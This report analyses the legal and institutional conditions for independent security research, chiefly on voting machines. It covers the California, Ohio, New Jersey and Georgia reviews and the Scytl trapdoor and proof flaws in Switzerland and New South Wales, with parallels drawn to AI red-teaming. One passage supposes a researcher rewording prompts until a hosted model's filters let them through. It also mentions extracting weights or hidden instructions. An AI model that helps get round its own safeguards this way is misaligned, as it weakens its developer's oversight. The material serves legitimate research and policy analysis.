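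The Hacking Policy Council was partly reassured by the outcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argued that the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own. This slightly overstates the finding, because Perlmutter found a violation unlikely on what she called a thin record, and a court could disagree. Still, a developer that sued a researcher under section 1201 for writing clever prompts would have to explain why the Copyright Office was wrong.

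### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under the Act if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000. Congress amended the Act in 2020 to make clear that it protects voting systems, including machines that never connect to the internet.

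For years, courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Under the broad reading, a person who was allowed to use a computer committed a crime by using it for a forbidden purpose. A company could then have made research, or any other use it disliked, a crime by forbidding it in its terms of service.

The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren had not done that, although he had misused information from the database. The ruling went against the position Voatz had urged in its brief.

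In a footnote to the decision, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. A company can therefore still argue that its terms barred researchers from part of its system, even if no password did.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. Its definition of that research closely follows the copyright exemption. The person must be testing for or correcting a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to improve security. The definition does not cover people who find flaws in order to extort money from the manufacturer, which ES&S's security chief said he had seen people do. The policy also tells prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke the terms of service of a website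 open to the general public.

This policy guides how prosecutors use their discretion, and the department can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also has the same gap that the AI researchers complained of in copyright law. HackerOne (2025) told the White House science office that the policy does not explicitly cover people who test AI systems for harms unrelated to security, such as bias, and that they therefore still face legal risk. In April 2024, HackerOne had first asked the department to protect such research, according to its *Public Policy* page.

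### A used voting machine and a hosted AI model

Suppose one researcher buys a tabulator at a county's surplus auction and finds that its software is encrypted. A second researcher opens an ordinary account with an AI developer and tests whether its model gives worse advice to people with foreign names. The model's filters block some of the questions, so the second researcher rewords them until they get through.

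The first researcher can break the encryption, because the exemption covers a lawfully acquired machine. It would probably not cover a machine that turned out to be stolen, so a researcher who borrows a machine from an anonymous source, as Hari Prasad did in India, takes a greater risk. Studying the software usually means copying it. The exemption is no defence to an ordinary claim of copyright infringement, but fair use may be. Federal appeals courts have accepted since the 1990s that people may copy a program to understand how it works if they have no other way to find out.

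The vendor's best argument is the one ES&S made about DEF CON, that buying a machine does not include a licence for its software. The argument has some support in *Vernor v. Autodesk*, where a federal appeals court held in 2010 that a person who buys software second-hand does not own the copy if the original customer only had a licence. But the buyer in that case wanted to resell the software, and no court has applied the ruling to someone testing a voting machine.

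The other laws threaten the first researcher less. Hacking law barely applies to a machine on its owner's workbench, although that would change if the researcher connected it to a working election system. The researcher never signed the vendor's contract, so the vendor would have to pursue the county for breaking it. Trade secret law also favours someone who works from the machine alone, because the federal statute of 2016 does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. Using leaked source code is riskier, because the user may know that the leaker had a duty to keep it confidential.

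The second researcher cannot use the security exemption because the developer owns the servers and has not authorised the test, and because the study concerns bias, not security. By Perlmutter's reasoning, the researcher probably does not need one, since rewording a question does not break a digital lock. Trade secret law is not much of an obstacle either if the researcher only records answers that the developer supplies to any customer. It would be a greater obstacle if the researcher tried to extract the model's weights or hidden instructions.

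Hacking law is less certain. The developer gave the researcher an account, and *Van Buren* makes it hard to argue that asking a prohibited question exceeds authorised access. The Justice Department's position on terms of service also helps the researcher, although the department's protection for security research may not apply to a study of bias. The risk rises sharply if the developer closes the account and the researcher opens another under a different name. In 2016, a federal appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a company had broken the hacking law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

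The second researcher, who is testing a hosted model, is limited mainly by contract. Opening the account meant accepting terms that may forbid bypassing safeguards or sending too many queries. The developer can sue for breach, but it seldom needs to, because suspending the account ends the study. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that researchers feared suspensions with no chance to appeal. The buyer of the tabulator can keep working during a legal dispute, but the researcher testing the hosted model can continue only as long as the developer allows it, unless the developer has promised in advance not to suspend researchers.

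## What did access ordered by states and courts reveal?

In 2007, California and Ohio gave researchers voting machines in current use and their source code, which uninvited testers had lacked. The researchers found serious flaws in every system they examined, although all had passed certification. Court-ordered examinations in New Jersey and Georgia had similar results. Officials responded very differently. California withdrew its approval of the machines a week after releasing the first findings. As of October 2026, Georgia had still not installed a security update that federal authorities certified in 2023.

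### California's Top-to-Bottom Review, 2007

Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, ordered a review of the voting systems certified for use in the state. State law and many vendors' certification agreements let her examine a system at any time and charge the vendor for the examination, according to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007). If a vendor refused, she could start decertifying its system immediately. A vendor could withhold from the review a system it was replacing, but if the replacement came late, Bowen could restrict the old touchscreens to disabled voters and require a hand audit of every vote cast on them.

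The University of California ran the review under contract. David Wagner, who had just warned Congress about the laboratories' incentives, led the teams that read source code and documents. Matt Bishop of the university's Davis campus led the accessibility tests and the "red teams", which tried to break into the machines. A separate team of six or seven people examined each vendor's code, according to the California Secretary of State. Alex Halderman and Ariel Feldman, from the Princeton study, now had access to Diebold's source code.

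The red teams could look for any weakness. Under the plan, they were to have complete source code, documentation and working hardware, and to consider attackers with plenty of money or help from inside the vendor. Testing took place at secure state premises in Sacramento, and the source code could leave only for other secure sites that Bowen approved in writing. Every reviewer signed a non-disclosure agreement that kept the vendors' code confidential, but Bowen published the teams' reports, leaving out the details most useful to an attacker.

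The reviewers had little time because Bowen had to decide by early August. Under state law, withdrawing approval had no effect on elections in the following six months, and California had moved its presidential primary to 5 February 2008. The red team that attacked Sequoia's system started on 12 June and had a little over four weeks, according to UCSB, the university's Santa Barbara campus. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier quoted Bishop's complaint that some documents arrived on 13 July, a week before the deadline, and some useful software never arrived. Matt Blaze, who led the review of Sequoia's code, said his team spent its first week waiting for the code and was working around the clock by the end.

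The teams examined three of the eight systems on Bowen's list and found serious problems in each:

- **Diebold:** The reviewers discovered ways to infect the machines with malware that steals votes.
- **Hart InterCivic:** Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*, warned that some flaws might have no simple and effective fix. They deliberately did not say whether California should use the system, because that also depended on how officials ran it.
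- **Sequoia:** Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007), with the rest of Blaze's team, reported "significant security weaknesses throughout the Sequoia system".

The red teams compromised all three systems. Ed Felten was struck by how often the vendors had made the same mistakes. All three systems used encryption keys that nobody could change, protected the databases on their central tabulators poorly, and stored votes in a way that endangered the secret ballot. Each had already passed both federal testing and California's own certification. Bowen's office had referred to "major flaws in the federal testing regime" when it announced the review.

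On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from the Diebold and Sequoia systems and from the Hart version that the teams had tested, then reapproved them with conditions. She limited the number of Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens that counties could use. EFF reported that if a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service, hand-audit every vote cast on it and reinstall its software. Bowen set lighter auditing rules for Hart's machines, which she considered less vulnerable in some ways, and did not limit their number.

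ES&S fared worst, although the teams had not tested its equipment. Bowen withdrew approval outright from its InkaVote Plus system, used in Los Angeles County, because the company had not complied with the review. The system then had its own source code review and red-team test, with reports dated October, and Bowen conditionally approved it in January 2008.

Before learning of these decisions, Schneier had complained that vendors faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate, but ES&S did face one. It was harder to dismiss his related worry that a vendor that hands over its worst code four weeks late may get a shallow review, and that officials may then announce that the system has survived rigorous testing.

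### Ohio's EVEREST study, 2007

Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study that autumn. Teams from two universities and a security firm did most of the work at their home institutions between 1 October and 7 December, according to her office's report, *EVEREST Evaluation and Validation of Election-Related Equipment Standards and Testing* (2007). They had machines and source code from Hart, Diebold (by then renamed Premier) and ES&S. California's teams had not examined ES&S's main systems.

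Government Technology reported that Brunner announced "critical security failures". According to The Brad Blog's *'Critical Security Failures' Leads Ohio Sec. of State to Recommend Ban*, she called for a ban on touchscreen machines and polling-place scanners, so that counties would count all paper ballots centrally. Her researchers had roughly twice as long as California's red teams, but her proposals did not take effect as quickly as Bowen's orders, and many Ohio counties still used touchscreens in the 2008 presidential election.

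### New Jersey's court-ordered examination, 2008

Sequoia's legal threat had stopped Union County from sending a machine to Princeton in March 2008. Three months later, Judge Linda Feinberg of New Jersey's Superior Court ordered the company to let a team led by Andrew Appel, one of the two professors it had warned, examine the AVC Advantage and its source code. This was far more access than the county had offered, and the licence terms that had worried the county did not prevent it. Appel was the expert witness for voters and a state legislator who had been suing the state since 2004 over its paperless machines.

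The team had about a month. A protective order kept Sequoia's trade secrets confidential but allowed the researchers to publish their report 30 days after delivering it to the court. They delivered it at the start of September. On 24 September, after objections from Sequoia, Feinberg told them not to release it on the agreed date. She let them publish it, with some passages removed, on 17 October, less than three weeks before the presidential election.

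Appel's team showed that an attacker could take over an AVC Advantage in seven minutes by prying out one memory chip and pressing in another. The new chip could hold a program that moved votes between candidates during an election but behaved normally during tests. The team also found that programming errors had caused the wrong party totals in the February primary. Sequoia had blamed poll workers for pressing the wrong buttons, but a correctly written program would have ignored those presses.

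In February 2010 Feinberg ruled that New Jersey could keep the machines despite the report, but she ordered the state to tighten security and have a panel of computer experts assess them again.

### Washington DC's open trial, 2010

The elections board in Washington DC invited outside testing without a court order. It had built a website where overseas voters could return completed ballots, and a few weeks before the November 2010 election it held a mock election and invited anyone to attack the site. The system's source code was public.

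A University of Michigan team led by Halderman broke in within 48 hours. It took over the election server, changed every vote, uncovered almost every secret ballot and added film and television characters as candidates, according to an article by Halderman and Vanessa Teague carried by Gizmodo Australia. The board's staff did not notice for nearly two business days, and then only because the attackers had made the site play Michigan's fight song after each vote.

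The board dropped the plan to accept votes through the website but still let overseas voters download blank ballots from it. This was easy because no voter yet relied on the system. California had already spent or set aside about $450 million for new voting equipment when Bowen's review began, so rejecting every flawed machine would have been far more expensive and disruptive.

### Curling v. Raffensperger in Georgia, 2017–2025

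Georgia voters and the Coalition for Good Governance, a campaign group, sued the state in 2017 over its paperless Diebold touchscreens. These were the same models California had decertified ten years earlier, and Georgia had not patched the flaws, according to Halderman (2023). Judge Amy Totenberg ordered the state to replace them by the start of 2020. Georgia bought a new system from Dominion, in which voters choose candidates on a touchscreen and the machine prints a ballot for a separate scanner to count. The plaintiffs then challenged that system too.

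In September 2020 Totenberg let the plaintiffs' experts, Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University, test a touchscreen and a scanner. The machines were set up as they would be for a real election and came with the cards and passwords that poll workers use. A protective order kept the work confidential, and cameras recorded it continuously. In about 12 person-weeks of work, the researchers found vulnerabilities in nearly every part of the system that an attacker could reach.

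The most serious flaw involved the file that lists the races and candidates. County staff prepare this file on a central computer and carry it to every touchscreen on USB sticks. Halderman and Springall found that a doctored file could install malicious software on a touchscreen that loaded it. An attacker who broke into the central computer could therefore infect touchscreens at all the county's polling places without handling them.

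The printed ballot did not remove this danger. It shows the voter's choices as text, but the scanner reads only a QR code, a barcode that people cannot read. Malicious software could change the code without changing the text, and only checking the paper ballots would expose the difference. It could also change both, and then only voters who read their printouts carefully could catch it. In a mock election that Halderman ran with hacked machines, about 6 per cent of voters reported that their ballots were wrong.

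#### Two years under seal

The researchers filed their report under seal on 1 July 2021. The state's lawyers received it that day, but the court did not have it sent to Dominion until December. In February 2022 the court let the researchers give the report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, so that other states using the equipment could learn of the problems.

CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (June 2022) confirmed nine flaws and recommended fixing them as soon as possible. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election, and said careful use of existing safeguards could prevent or detect attacks that use them. Halderman thought the advisory gave other states too little detail to judge which fixes were urgent.

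By May 2023, Dominion had produced an update and the federal commission had certified it. A group of computer security experts argued in *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023) that continued secrecy harms users once a vendor has had time to fix the flaws. The plaintiffs, Dominion, CISA and Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, all asked the court to unseal the report. The court released it in June, nearly two years after the researchers filed it, with a few technical details removed at their suggestion.

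#### The update Georgia did not install

Raffensperger announced in 2023 that Georgia would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. His office said an earlier installation was impractical. Georgia would have had to update tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners, at an estimated cost of $15 million, according to Groves (2026), in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*. After the election, the legislature did not provide the money, and in 2026 Raffensperger's office did not ask for it.

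That summer a Princeton researcher, Max Springer, used an AI assistant and public records to work out, with fair certainty, how more than 2,200 people in two Georgia counties had voted in the May primary. He exploited a privacy flaw in Dominion's scanners that Halderman and his students had found outside the lawsuit. The flaw does not let anyone change votes. The same update was meant to fix it.

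In August, Georgia's State Election Board considered a rule that would have forced Raffensperger to install the update. A lawyer for his office replied that the state had not certified the update and that the work would take months. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reported that the board rejected the rule, partly because some members doubted they had the power to impose it. WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026) reported that a divided board changed course around 1 October and voted to require the update. Early voting was less than two weeks away, and election officials and voting experts said it was too late, according to *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (Groves, 2026).

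#### A case dismissed without a ruling on security

The lawsuit went to trial in January 2024. On 31 March 2025 Totenberg dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not proved that the system's problems had kept them from voting or kept their votes from being counted. They therefore had no standing to sue, so she could not rule on whether the system was secure enough. Raffensperger overstated the ruling when he called it a "resounding vindication of Georgia's elections", a comment reported in ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting system*.

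Totenberg credited the plaintiffs with exposing substantial concerns and prompting new laws. One of those laws, passed in 2024, required Georgia to stop using QR codes on ballots by July 2026. Legislators did not fund the change, and in June 2026 they postponed it to 2028. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for nearly $6 million in legal fees, according to Clark Hill (2025), the law firm that represented the state.

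### Were the test conditions unrealistic?

Vendors and county officials objected that California's testers had advantages no real attacker would have. Bishop (2007) acknowledged in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams had made no allowance for locks, seals or other precautions. The teams had also assumed that an attacker might know the source code, which was reasonable because Diebold's code had been on the internet in 2003.

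Blaze thought the criticism was unfair. He wrote that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' own security features "simply don't work properly", and the source code reviews showed why. This means officials were relying almost entirely on locks, seals and staff to stop an attacker from changing the result of a Californian election, though it does not prove that an attacker could have done so.

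Dominion made the same kind of objection in more detail. In March 2022 it hired MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, to respond to Halderman's report. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) accepted for the sake of argument that his attacks worked technically. It argued that researchers with unlimited access to a device and its passcodes could probably break into any manufacturer's product. It considered six attacks and judged them all "operationally infeasible" in a real election. It said five would affect too few votes to matter, because an attacker would have to tamper with one device at a time. The sixth, through the county's central computer, could spread, but MITRE said access controls would stop it. It also said audits could catch a changed QR code.

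Halderman replied that testers routinely receive passwords and that an attacker could bypass the passwords anyway. Georgia required a statistical audit of only one contest every two years, so most races would have gone unchecked. MITRE had tested nothing, because Dominion gave it no equipment or software. MITRE did have Halderman's report. The plaintiffs asked the court to punish Dominion for giving MITRE an unredacted copy while the report was under seal, according to Law360 (2022).

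MITRE's conclusion about the attack that could spread depended on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that access to Dominion's hardware and software was strictly and effectively controlled. That assumption did not hold in Georgia, where local officials in Coffee County had let outsiders copy the state's election software in early 2021. In June 2023, more than 25 security experts urged MITRE to retract the report, but the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023) cited it as confirmation that "the toughest safeguards" protected Georgia's elections.

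Halderman's report didn't come from a disinterested party either, since the plaintiffs had commissioned it. But CISA, which had no stake in the lawsuit, confirmed his technical findings. MITRE was right that breaking into a machine in a laboratory is easier than changing an election result, and CISA agreed that an attacker would need access to the machines, the central computer or the files. The disagreement is mostly about how well 159 counties guard their equipment, and that disagreement is a poor reason to leave known flaws unfixed.

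### Why some reviews changed more than others

The California review had quick effects because Bowen, who ordered it, could also ban the machines. Vendors needed her approval to sell in the state, and she had committed to making a decision before anyone knew the results. In Georgia, the court could compel access but never decided whether the machines were acceptable, and the official who could have ordered the update was the defendant. Federal certification did not force the update either. According to Halderman, the Election Assistance Commission said that none of the flaws he reported violated its certification requirements, so the unpatched version could stay in use.

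The Californian teams found many flaws, though more time would have helped. A short deadline is most misleading when reviewers find little, because nobody can tell whether the system is sound or the reviewers ran out of time. The Georgia researchers were not rushed in this way, but their findings then stayed under seal so long that other states could not act on the full report.

Thorough reviews were cheap compared with the equipment. California expected to spend about $1.8 million, or $262,000 per system, with vendors paying half. Much of the state's share came from a federal grant in one year's budget. California planned to run the same kinds of tests, at the vendor's expense, when it certified new systems, but few other places made such reviews routine. Halderman described the Georgia examination as the first comprehensive, independent study of a widely used American voting machine in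 more than ten years.

A single examination also doesn't let the examiners check later repairs. Dominion told CISA that later versions of its software had fixed the flaws. When the report became public in 2023, Halderman and Springall did not have access to the updated software, so they could not say whether the fixes worked.

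## What did one shared flaw show in Switzerland and New South Wales?

In March 2019, researchers reading the source code of a Swiss internet voting system found that whoever ran it could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was right. A federal rule had required the operator, Swiss Post, to publish the code. The Australian state of New South Wales was holding an election that month with software from the same vendor, the Spanish company Scytl, but outsiders could see its code only if they agreed to keep quiet about it. The state's electoral commission soon admitted that its system, iVote, had the same flaw. When the researchers found a second flaw, the commission said it did not affect iVote, but almost eight months later one of the researchers showed that it did.

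### iVote in 2015

About 280,000 people voted through iVote in the March 2015 state election, roughly 5 per cent of the total. Halderman and Teague (2015), in *The New South Wales iVote System*, called it the world's largest deployment of online voting at that point. The commission had carried out security studies beforehand, and officials assured the public that nobody could tamper with a vote. The commission had not released the source code for any of the servers.

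Alex Halderman, whose team had broken into Washington, D.C.'s trial voting site in 2010, and Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer at the University of Melbourne, therefore studied the parts of the New South Wales system that they could reach from outside. They read the code that the voting site sent to every visitor's browser. Neither could vote in the state, so they stopped at the login page and experimented on a practice site that the commission had opened to everyone.

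The main voting server was well protected, but the voting page also loaded visitor-tracking software from another company's server, which still accepted an obsolete form of encryption. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, for instance through an insecure wifi point, could break that encryption with about $100 of rented computing time and replace the tracking software with malicious code that would run inside the voting page. Halderman and Teague wrote a demonstration that changed a vote before the browser encrypted it, and tried it only on their own practice votes. Voters could check their votes by phoning a separate service that read them back, but they got the phone number from the same website, so an attacker could have sent them to a fake service.

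On the afternoon of Friday 20 March, the pair reported the flaw to CERT Australia, the national computer emergency team, which told the commission. The commission removed the tracking software around midday on Saturday. Voting had been open for five days by then, and people had cast about 66,000 votes. The final seat in the state's upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

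The commission replied that the claims were overstated, according to Computerworld's *NSW Electoral Commission defends iVote system*. Its chief information officer, Ian Brightwell, described the research as part of efforts by "well-funded, well-managed anti-internet voting lobby groups", according to EFF, although he accepted that someone could have manipulated votes. Both researchers were unpaid advisers to Verified Voting, a group critical of internet voting. EFF had its own ties to the dispute, since Halderman and Verified Voting had both been its clients. In a written response quoted by the blogger Juvonen, the commission also complained that the researchers had sent their report to CERT Australia and the media, when "the correct agency" was the commission.

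The complaint about CERT Australia is weak, because the commission had the report and a fix within a day. Halderman and Teague say they published their findings only after the fix. Their views on internet voting were publicly known, but the commission's repair confirmed that the flaw was real.

Halderman and Teague argued that secrecy around the code had kept them from reporting these problems before the election. This is only partly convincing for the flaw they demonstrated, which was in the settings of another company's server. The attack on such servers became public less than two weeks before voting opened. Their argument is stronger for the parts of iVote they could not see. Where they could compare the published documents with the code in the browser, the documents did not match the code on how iVote encrypted votes.

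The commission kept the system. Brightwell was still arguing for it at a conference in May, according to iTnews' *NSW Electoral Commission answers iVote critics*. The NSW Electoral Commission says Roger Wilkins, who reviewed iVote's security after a parliamentary committee asked for a study, found it adequate for the 2019 election.

### What researchers had to sign in 2019

Swiss Post, the national postal company, also bought its voting system, sVote, from Scytl. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016, with permission to offer it to up to half of their voters. Swiss Post now wanted version 2.1 certified for all voters, and a federal ordinance requires public review of systems used on that scale. Haines, Lewis and colleagues quote the ordinance in *How not to prove your election outcome*. The source code must be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet", and anyone may examine,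 modify and run it and publish studies of it.

Swiss Post nevertheless attached a contract to the official copy. In New South Wales, the commission offered researchers access twice, once before and once after the March election. The three sets of terms compare as follows.

| | Swiss Post, February 2019 | New South Wales, before the election | New South Wales, from 30 July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
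| Who could see the code | Anyone who accepted the access agreement | Researchers who registered and signed a confidentiality deed | Approved "qualified reviewers", for one year |
| Silence about a flaw | 45 days after the last exchange with the owners about it | Up to five years, by Teague's account | At least 45 days, after a compulsory report to Scytl |
| Law on the code | Publication required, studies allowed | A crime to disclose code without the commission's permission | The same |

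The five-year figure comes from Teague, who gave it to Computerworld, according to CIO's *NSW Electoral Commission invites scrutiny of iVote source code* (2019). A parliamentary inquiry later heard the same figure, according to iTnews' *NSW govt agrees to open iVote code to public six months*. The iTnews article also reports that, under state law, anyone who discloses the voting system's source code without the commission's authorisation faces a fine of $22,000, two years in prison, or both. A reviewer who passed the code to a colleague for a second opinion therefore risked criminal prosecution as well as a lawsuit.

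The Swiss term was shorter, at 45 days, but it ran from the last communication with the owners about the flaw, so each new exchange could restart it. An owner could in principle have postponed publication indefinitely by continuing to ask questions. The ordinance entitled anyone to publish studies, but the contract let the operator decide when. AI developers and their evaluators also have to settle who controls the timing of publication.

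The team that reported the trapdoor never accepted those terms. Its members were Teague, Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society in Canada, and Olivier Pereira of the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium. They downloaded a copy of the Swiss code from an unofficial site, and researchers with official access confirmed that it was genuine. In slides from a talk that October, Lewis (2019) said the team had decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreement but to contact Swiss Post "as a courtesy". The team then agreed a timetable for publication with Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery, the government office responsible for the ordinance, so Swiss Post got advance notice even though no contract required it.

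In a statement of 22 February, Scytl (2019) said it would answer only comments made through the official channel, because nobody could guarantee that other copies of the code were authentic. It attributed most of the criticism so far to misunderstandings. It also said that "no vulnerability has been found in the cryptographic protocols", but the researchers published one less than three weeks later.

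### How the shuffle proof works

An internet voting system has to count encrypted votes without revealing who cast which. If a server decrypted the votes in the order they arrived, its operator could match each one to a voter. To prevent this, sVote passed the votes through four servers in turn, called mixers. Each one shuffled the votes and encrypted them again, so that nobody could match the votes going in with the votes coming out.

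This protects the secret ballot, but a mixer could secretly replace some of the votes. Each mixer therefore had to publish a shuffle proof, which should convince anyone who checks it that the outgoing votes are the incoming votes in a different order, without revealing the order.

The proof relies on a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read it before its owner opens it, and the owner should not be able to change what is inside. The mixer commits to the order it will use, then has to respond to challenges that it could not predict when it made the commitment.

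A toy version needs only small numbers. Everyone agrees to use g = 2 and h = 8, and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. To commit to a message m, the mixer picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ × hʳ mod 23.

Suppose the message is 5 and r is 4. Then 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, and 8⁴ is 4,096, which leaves 2. The mixer multiplies the remainders and publishes 18. To open the commitment later, it reveals 5 and 4, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

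The mixer could also open the same commitment as message 2 with r = 5. Here 2² is 4 and 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16, and 4 × 16 = 64, which again leaves 18. Every message from 0 to 10 has some r that gives 18, so the published number does not reveal the message. But a mixer that can find the other values of r can change its message after committing to it.

Anyone who knows that 8 = 2³ can easily find them, because the commitment is then 2 raised to the power m + 3r. Powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps in this system, so only the remainder of m + 3r after division by 11 matters. Both openings give m + 3r = 17. To switch to message 9, a mixer can use r = 10, which gives 9 + 30 = 39, and both 39 and 17 leave a remainder of 6. The exponent 3 is the trapdoor, and anyone who knows it can switch messages at will.

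In the toy example, anyone can find the exponent 3 by trying a few powers. The real system used a prime of more than 600 digits, and with a prime that large, nobody has a practical way to find the exponent from h. The commitment is therefore safe as long as nobody made h by choosing the exponent first.

### What the trapdoor allowed

Scytl's code generated its numbers that way. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, quote the lines of code in which each mixer picks a random exponent and raises a base number to it. To cheat, a mixer only had to keep the exponent instead of erasing it. The real scheme commits to many numbers at once, but the same trick works as in the toy example.

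In the first part of the shuffle proof, the mixer shows that the numbers in its commitment are a reordering in which every incoming vote appears once. In the second part, it shows that it applied this reordering to the votes. A cheating mixer opens the commitment honestly in the first part, then opens it as different numbers in the second.

In the researchers' example, two of four votes are for the same candidate. When the mixer opens its commitment the second time, it uses one outgoing vote to represent both of them and gives the next outgoing vote a weight of zero. The check then passes no matter what that vote contains. The team released a worked demonstration with its paper. According to the attached notes by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, incoming votes for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7 came out as votes for 2, 3, 3 and 7, which put candidate 3 ahead of candidate 2, and the proof still passed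 verification.

This attack required the random numbers that voters' devices had used to encrypt the votes being replaced. An attacker could get them by infecting the devices, or if the devices produced poor random numbers. A second version did not need these numbers but worked only with particular election settings. Both versions required control of a mixer, so the attacker would have to be an insider or someone who had broken in. That requirement offers only limited reassurance, because the proof was meant to protect the result from dishonest insiders.

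The remedy was to generate the numbers by a public procedure that anyone can rerun, so that nobody could have chosen the exponent in advance, and to have auditors check this. Scytl later said that its code already contained such a procedure. Haines and colleagues replied that the system was not using it and that, as far as they knew, none of the official audits had noticed. Scytl had also published a formal proof of the system's security. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound. They found no sign that anyone had created the trapdoor deliberately.

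### The flaw in the decryption proof

After the shuffle, the system has to decrypt the votes and show that it did so correctly. Publishing the decryption key would prove this, but it would also let everyone see how each person voted. sVote therefore produced another kind of proof, which confirms the decryption without revealing the key.

In its basic form, such a proof is an exchange between a server and a checker. The server sends a claim, the checker picks a random question, and the server can reliably answer it only if the claim is true. To avoid repeating this exchange with every auditor, election software instead calculates the question by putting the claim through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number. This works only if the whole claim goes into the calculation. Otherwise, a dishonest server can calculate the question, prepare an answer, and then choose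 the missing part of the claim to fit.

sVote left part of the claim out. An encrypted vote in the system consists of two numbers, and only one of them went into the calculation. A dishonest server could therefore "prove" that a valid vote had decrypted to nonsense, and officials would not count it. If the server knew which votes supported a party it disliked, it could cancel those. Cryptographers already knew about this kind of mistake.

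Like the first attack, this one required the server to know the random numbers behind the votes. It would also leave traces, because many meaningless votes should raise suspicion. But verification would formally pass, and the researchers expected that investigators who trusted the proof would probably blame the voters' devices rather than the server.

The team then found the same mistake in the vote-casting step. Swiss voters received a sheet by post with a secret code for each possible choice, and checked that the website sent back the code for their choice. A corrupted device could submit a meaningless vote and still get the code the voter expected. This finding was more urgent than the others because version 1.0 of sVote, which cantons had already used in elections, had the same problem.

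### From March to November 2019

The trapdoor paper came out on 12 March. While its three authors were discussing the flaw with Swiss Post, Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences and Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology each found it independently, according to an account that Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) published in July with two co-authors. Three separate discoveries within weeks suggest that experts could find the flaw fairly easily once they had the code, even though the official audits had missed it.

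New South Wales was in the middle of voting when the commission announced, to the researchers' surprise, that iVote had the same flaw. It said that the flaw did "not affect the use of iVote" because the machine that mixed the votes was not connected to any other computer. An attacker would need physical access to the machine, the right credentials and the right code. This was a fair answer to worries about hackers abroad, but it barely addressed insiders, the threat the proof was meant to guard against.

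The commission nevertheless had the software patched before it decrypted the votes, though it was poorly prepared to do so. CIO reported that the accounting firm PwC examined the commission's election procedures and found that the patching policy dated from 2012 and did not explain how to apply critical patches once officials had locked the system for an election.

On Friday 22 March, the day before polling day, the commission said that the patch was in place. It also responded to the flaw in the decryption proof, which the researchers had reported to it and were to publish on the Monday. iTnews' *Second flaw found in Swiss e-voting system* reported that the commission was "confident" that this flaw was "not relevant to the iVote system". Computerworld noted that the statement left it unclear whether iVote lacked the flaw or the commission merely thought it hard to exploit. The researchers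 had no way to find out, and members of the team wrote in the University of Melbourne's magazine, Pursuit (2019), that nobody could check the claim without the code.

If the three researchers had signed Swiss Post's agreement, they could not have published before the New South Wales polls closed. Counted from 12 March, the 45 days would have ended on 26 April, more than a month after the polls closed. Scytl could still have warned New South Wales privately, but the public could not have known whether it had.

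The Swiss authorities reacted more drastically. Once it was clear that the older system, version 1.0, also had a flaw, Swiss Post suspended it as well, and no canton used either version in the vote of May 2019. In June the Swiss government cited the findings when it delayed plans to make internet voting an official option, according to Lewis in *Evoting security research*. Swiss Post then announced that it would not offer its system for the October federal elections either. The Federal Chancellery also said it would review how it licensed and certified such systems, and that review led to Switzerland's current arrangements.

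In New South Wales the code became available on 30 July, four months after the election. Teague objected that reviewers could not tell whether the code they received matched what the state had used. "Showing us something afterwards proves nothing," she said in comments that CIO published. She joined the programme anyway and accepted its terms.

Her report became public on 14 November, 45 days after she had sent an earlier version to the commission and Scytl, as the agreement required. She had worked from Scytl's written description of the iVote protocol and had not yet inspected the code, according to Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW’s iVote platform confirmed by researcher* (2019). iVote's decryption proof differed slightly from the Swiss one, but the attack worked after a small change. She wrote that the commission's March assessment "was incorrect".

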